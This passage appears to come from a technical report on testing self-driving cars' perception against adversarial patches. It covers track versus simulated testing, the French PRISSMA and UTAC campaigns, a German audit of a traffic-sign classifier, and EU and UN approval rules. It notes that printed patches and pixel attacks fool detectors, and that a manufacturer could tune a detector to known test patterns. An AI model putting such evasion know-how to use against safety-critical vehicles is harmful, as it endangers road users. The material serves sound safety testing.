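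Public roads are still useful for testing the car without patches. Suppose the manufacturer adds a defence that raises an alarm when it detects a patch. If the defence raises no false alarms in 3,000 kilometres of ordinary driving, its true false-alarm rate is probably below one per 1,000 kilometres (at 95% confidence, if alarms occur independently). Testers can also record these drives and insert patches into the recordings.

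### Choosing what to print

Testing all 432 cells on a track would take 3,888 runs, with three runs per cell for each of a plain jacket, a neutral patch and an adversarial patch. At five minutes a run, that is 324 hours, many of them at night or in rain. Testing only 60 cells would take 45 hours, and those cells have to be chosen using the digital results.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* describes such a selection. The researchers showed candidate signs to the recognition system on a television screen and kept a few dozen that had a reasonable chance of fooling it on the road. From these they picked by hand a set with changes ranging from subtle to conspicuous. They printed these signs at full size and placed them around a closed range in the Negev desert. They had no access to the system's camera images, so they read its output from the car's internal data network and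 filmed each drive with a dashboard camera.

The researchers chose signs that they expected to work, which is a sensible way to find out whether a car can be fooled at all. But it can't show how well the screen test predicts the car's failures, because a sign that didn't work on the screen might still have fooled the car outdoors.

Testing some predicted passes closes that gap. Suppose the simulation predicts failures in 40 of the taxi's cells and passes in 392, and the track tests give these results:

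| Prediction | Cells | Cells tested on the track | Failures on the track | Estimated failures in all cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 40 | 20 | 16 (80%) | 32 |
| Pass | 392 | 40 | 2 (5%) | about 20 |

A team that printed only the predicted failures would report that the simulation was right 80% of the time, but would not learn that it found only 32 (62%) of the roughly 52 cells that really fail. The 20 or so it missed are more dangerous in practice because nobody would have fixed them.

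The estimate of 20 is rough, because two failures in 40 tests are compatible with a true rate between 0.6% and 17%, or between 2 and 66 undetected failures. Even with no failures, the team would have to test 59 predicted passes to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of them are wrong.

Such errors occurred beyond 3 metres with Yuan and Zhang's overlays, which predicted lower success rates than the printed patches achieved. The tester should draw most of the predicted passes at random, separately for day, twilight and night, because a hand-picked sample would contain the errors the tester already suspects. The tester can add a few from cells where the detector's confidence was only just above the threshold, but needs to count these separately so that they don't distort the estimate.

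Testers also have to decide which kinds of attack to test on the track. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) proposes ranking threats to AI components on four levels of concreteness, from theoretical research with no particular application to vulnerabilities exploited in practice. By that standard, a patch that has worked on a production car should be tested before one that has only worked on a public detector.

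### PRISSMA: virtual traffic on a real track

PRISSMA, a French research project that ran from April 2021 to April 2024, developed and tested ways to approve vehicles that use AI. The cases listed for its two track campaigns did not include adversarial patches, but the project is useful here because it combined simulation, test benches and track driving, and compared some of them directly.

*Carrying out the first evaluation test campaign in a controlled environment*, by Régnier, Boudali and colleagues, describes the augmented-reality tests in the campaign of early 2023. An automated Renault Zoé drove through a real junction at the Transpolis test site. The only other vehicles, a bus, a fire engine and two cars, were virtual. The software kept a digital twin of the Zoé at the same position in a virtual world, calculated which laser points the virtual vehicles would return, and merged them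 with the points from the real scanner. It had to finish before the next scan arrived and make nearer objects, real or virtual, hide the ones behind them.

One of the virtual cars drove behind the bus, out of the scanner's view. In some runs the Zoé avoided the bus and hit the car. In others it braked in time, or braked and still collided. Staging this with real vehicles so early in development would have been irresponsible. The testers could also repeat the virtual traffic exactly.

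The merged camera images were only for the people watching. Régnier and colleagues note that the same method could test camera perception if the simulator and the merging were realistic enough. A patch test would need to test camera perception, because a laser scanner mainly measures shape and distance, which a printed pattern on a jacket doesn't change.

Régnier and colleagues consider the augmented-reality results good enough to infer how the vehicle would behave in the real world. But their 2023 evidence was mostly qualitative because they had no accurate record of where everything was. For the next campaign, the researchers derived this ground truth from a satellite image of the site. Piperno, Dessaint and colleagues report in *Carrying out the second evaluation test campaign in a controlled environment* that the researchers also ran a hidden-pedestrian scenario with a physical dummy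 as well as a virtual one.

The researchers scored the car's perception by comparing maps of occupied and free space. Their measure compares the cost of driving to each point on two such maps, so an error counts for more if it would change the car's route. A patch test could weight errors in the same way. Losing a pedestrian for three frames is more serious if the pedestrian is in the taxi's path than on the far pavement, but an attack success rate counts both the same.

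Another part of PRISSMA compared physical and simulated images of pedestrians more directly. The researchers photographed 100 pedestrians at PAVIN, a test facility that can produce artificial fog, and rebuilt the facility as a 3D model. They also made hybrid images by recording the simulated scene with a real camera in a dark room. They ran a YOLO detector on all three kinds of image, in clear weather and in fog, and compared its precision and recall at IoU thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7. In the second campaign, they added a measure of image contrast and examined the effects of distance and of differences between pedestrians.

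This design suits patches well because it separates errors in the simulated scene from those of the camera. The tester would only have to add a printed patch to some of the jackets and its digital copy to the models. The comparison currently covers ordinary pedestrians, and a fog model that reproduces their outlines accurately could still blur a patch too much or too little.

### Proposed approval tests and the problem of familiar cases

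The French test organisation UTAC worked on the approval tests. It was concerned that vehicles that use AI may react differently when a test is repeated, fail after a small change, anticipate danger poorly, or perform well only in the official tests that their developers already know.

UTAC varied the 2023 protocols of Euro NCAP, the European consumer crash-test programme. In one test, a car is stationary in the emergency lane of a motorway. The testers changed this car's angle and how far it stuck out into the traffic lane, placed a pedestrian beside it, and put mud on the glass of the approaching car's laser scanner. They also worked on a method for quickly finding the limits of a vehicle's operational design domain, so that the most difficult tests could take place there.

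In 2024, UTAC repeated four of the scenarios with an updated prototype from the start-up Nexyad. The prototype generally reacted better than the year before and reached its limits under different conditions, but Piperno and colleagues found that their proposed tests and measures still worked. However, they were evaluating their own proposals, and the second campaign used only one vehicle. The prototype was also designed for anticipation rather than emergency braking.

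Tuning a car to known tests would be an especially large problem in patch testing. If every approval test used the same ten printed patterns, a manufacturer could train the detector on those ten and pass without making it safer against an eleventh. The defence Adyolo, when retrained on patched images, similarly scored much lower on kinds of patch left out of training. A test organisation could publish its method for making patches but keep the patterns secret and replace them regularly.

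### The German audit of a traffic-sign classifier

To address approval from a security perspective, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security worked with the car-parts supplier ZF and the testing company TÜV Informationstechnik to draw up 50 requirements for AI in vehicles. They cover performance, robustness, explainability, monitoring and documentation, and are graded by the four risk levels the car industry already uses for functional safety.

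In *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications*, Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues tried out three of the 50 requirements on a traffic-sign classifier they had trained for the purpose on 43 types of German signs. The classifier received images already cropped to the sign, so the audit didn't test whether a car would find the sign.

| Requirement | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
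| Performance must stay within the allowed worst-case error | Accuracy above 90% in simulated heavy rain | About 79%: failed |
| The same requirement | Accuracy above 90% under a digital attack | About 21%: failed |
| Training, test and evaluation data must be independent | Check of the code and documentation | Passed |
| The model's decisions must be explained | Maps of the image areas that influenced the decision, for 60 images of each type | Passed |

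The heavy-rain test used 2,580 images, so chance can't explain the 11-point shortfall. However, the choice of rain and the 90% limit were examples. Alagarswamy and colleagues say that experts would have to set both for a real system, taking its operational design domain into account. Whoever chooses the worst case could pick a mild one instead, and the two cases in this audit differed by 58 points.

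The digital attack changed pixels across the whole image, with a budget of 0.3. If this is the usual limit per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, a mid-grey pixel could end up anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8, and the change would be easy to see. The attack also wasn't confined to a patch, so the 21% can't be used to estimate the effect of a sticker on a sign. Alagarswamy and colleagues regard physical attacks as the larger threat and call for audits with real hardware at test facilities.

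The classifier passed the explanation test because its decisions depended mostly on the centre of the image, where the sign is. A patch stuck to the sign lies in the same area, so a classifier can pass this test even if its decisions depend on the patch.

BSI's *Automated driving as an AI application area* describes the project as a first step towards an official technical guideline. The project's successor, AIMobilityAudit, was meant to produce concrete test criteria, according to B2B Cyber Security. The consultancy ADVISORI reports in *Digital attack surfaces in the car* that it produced a process for deriving and evaluating such criteria, and that large gaps remain in standards and in verifiable requirements. In January 2025, BSI submitted *Process Guidelines for Derivation and Practical Evaluation of AI Security Requirements* (2025), which probably grew out of the project, to the UN working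 party on automated vehicles. Such a process helps an auditor work out what a particular car should withstand, but it does not set a common pass mark for patched signs.

### What approval rules require of a simulation

Before a manufacturer can sell a new type of vehicle in the EU, a national authority has to approve it. The manufacturer has to show that the vehicle meets the technical requirements, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). EU Regulation 2022/1426 sets out how this is done for fully automated vehicles. The authority examines the safety concept and the manufacturer's safety management, and physical tests cover the most relevant traffic scenarios. The manufacturer may also submit simulation results if the virtual toolchain, meaning all the models and programs used to produce them, passes a credibility assessment.

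The assessment considers five properties: what the simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what skills its users need, and whether it is suitable for assessing the system within its ODD. The manufacturer must state the simulation's assumptions and limits, check the software for errors, compare its results with physical tests and estimate the remaining uncertainty.

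A toolchain is therefore credible only for a particular use. It might accurately predict how well plain jackets are detected and still overstate the effect of a patch, as AdvScene did beyond 3 metres. A manufacturer that wants to use simulated patch tests as evidence would need to pair them with matching tests of printed patches, at the taxi's braking distances and in each kind of light. The regulation doesn't prescribe such a test, and its traffic scenarios don't include patched signs or clothing.

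The UN adopted its first global rules for fully automated vehicles, a Global Technical Regulation and a UN Regulation, on 24 June 2026. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gives late July 2026 as the date they take effect, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027, which better fits the usual waiting period for a UN Regulation.

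The proposed Global Technical Regulation combines virtual, track and real-world testing (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). Virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). The proposal also requires a safety management system, monitoring of vehicles in service, and a safety case, which is a documented argument that the system can drive safely (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on these three requirements than on fixed tests with pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

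Draft guidance explains how to apply the rules to particular vehicles but creates no new obligations. According to GlobalAutoRegs, its topics include the ODD, tests that confirm the manufacturer's claims and the credibility of simulations, but not deliberate manipulation of camera images. A manufacturer could include patch tests in the safety case, and an authority could ask about them. But without a fixed test, two manufacturers could use very different patches and both present the results as evidence of robustness.

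ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is guidance on the safety of AI in road vehicles, not an approval rule. It calls for an assurance argument, which links the safety requirements for the AI system to evidence that it meets them. Because the ODD is complex and changes over time, developers usually can't guarantee that an AI system will never make errors. Held, an engineer, explains that they therefore have to keep monitoring the system in service and checking whether the argument still holds. If a shirt that confuses the taxi's detector came into fashion, the developers would have to revise the argument and possibly the detector. However, ISO/PAS 8800 mainly covers safety. The industry's standard for deliberate attacks is ISO/SAE 21434, which has no specific guidance for AI, according to Alagarswamy and colleagues.

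UN Regulation 155 is the main approval rule covering attacks on vehicles. Its current text, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025), requires a certified system for managing cyber security and lists threats and countermeasures. Alagarswamy and colleagues found that the regulation did not consider the particular weaknesses of AI. Piperno and colleagues objected in 2024 that Regulation 155 and similar rules mainly require audits rather than standardised track tests. In January 2026, the UN's informal group on AI in vehicles was still working on definitions and a collection of use cases, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence informal group status report to GRVA*.
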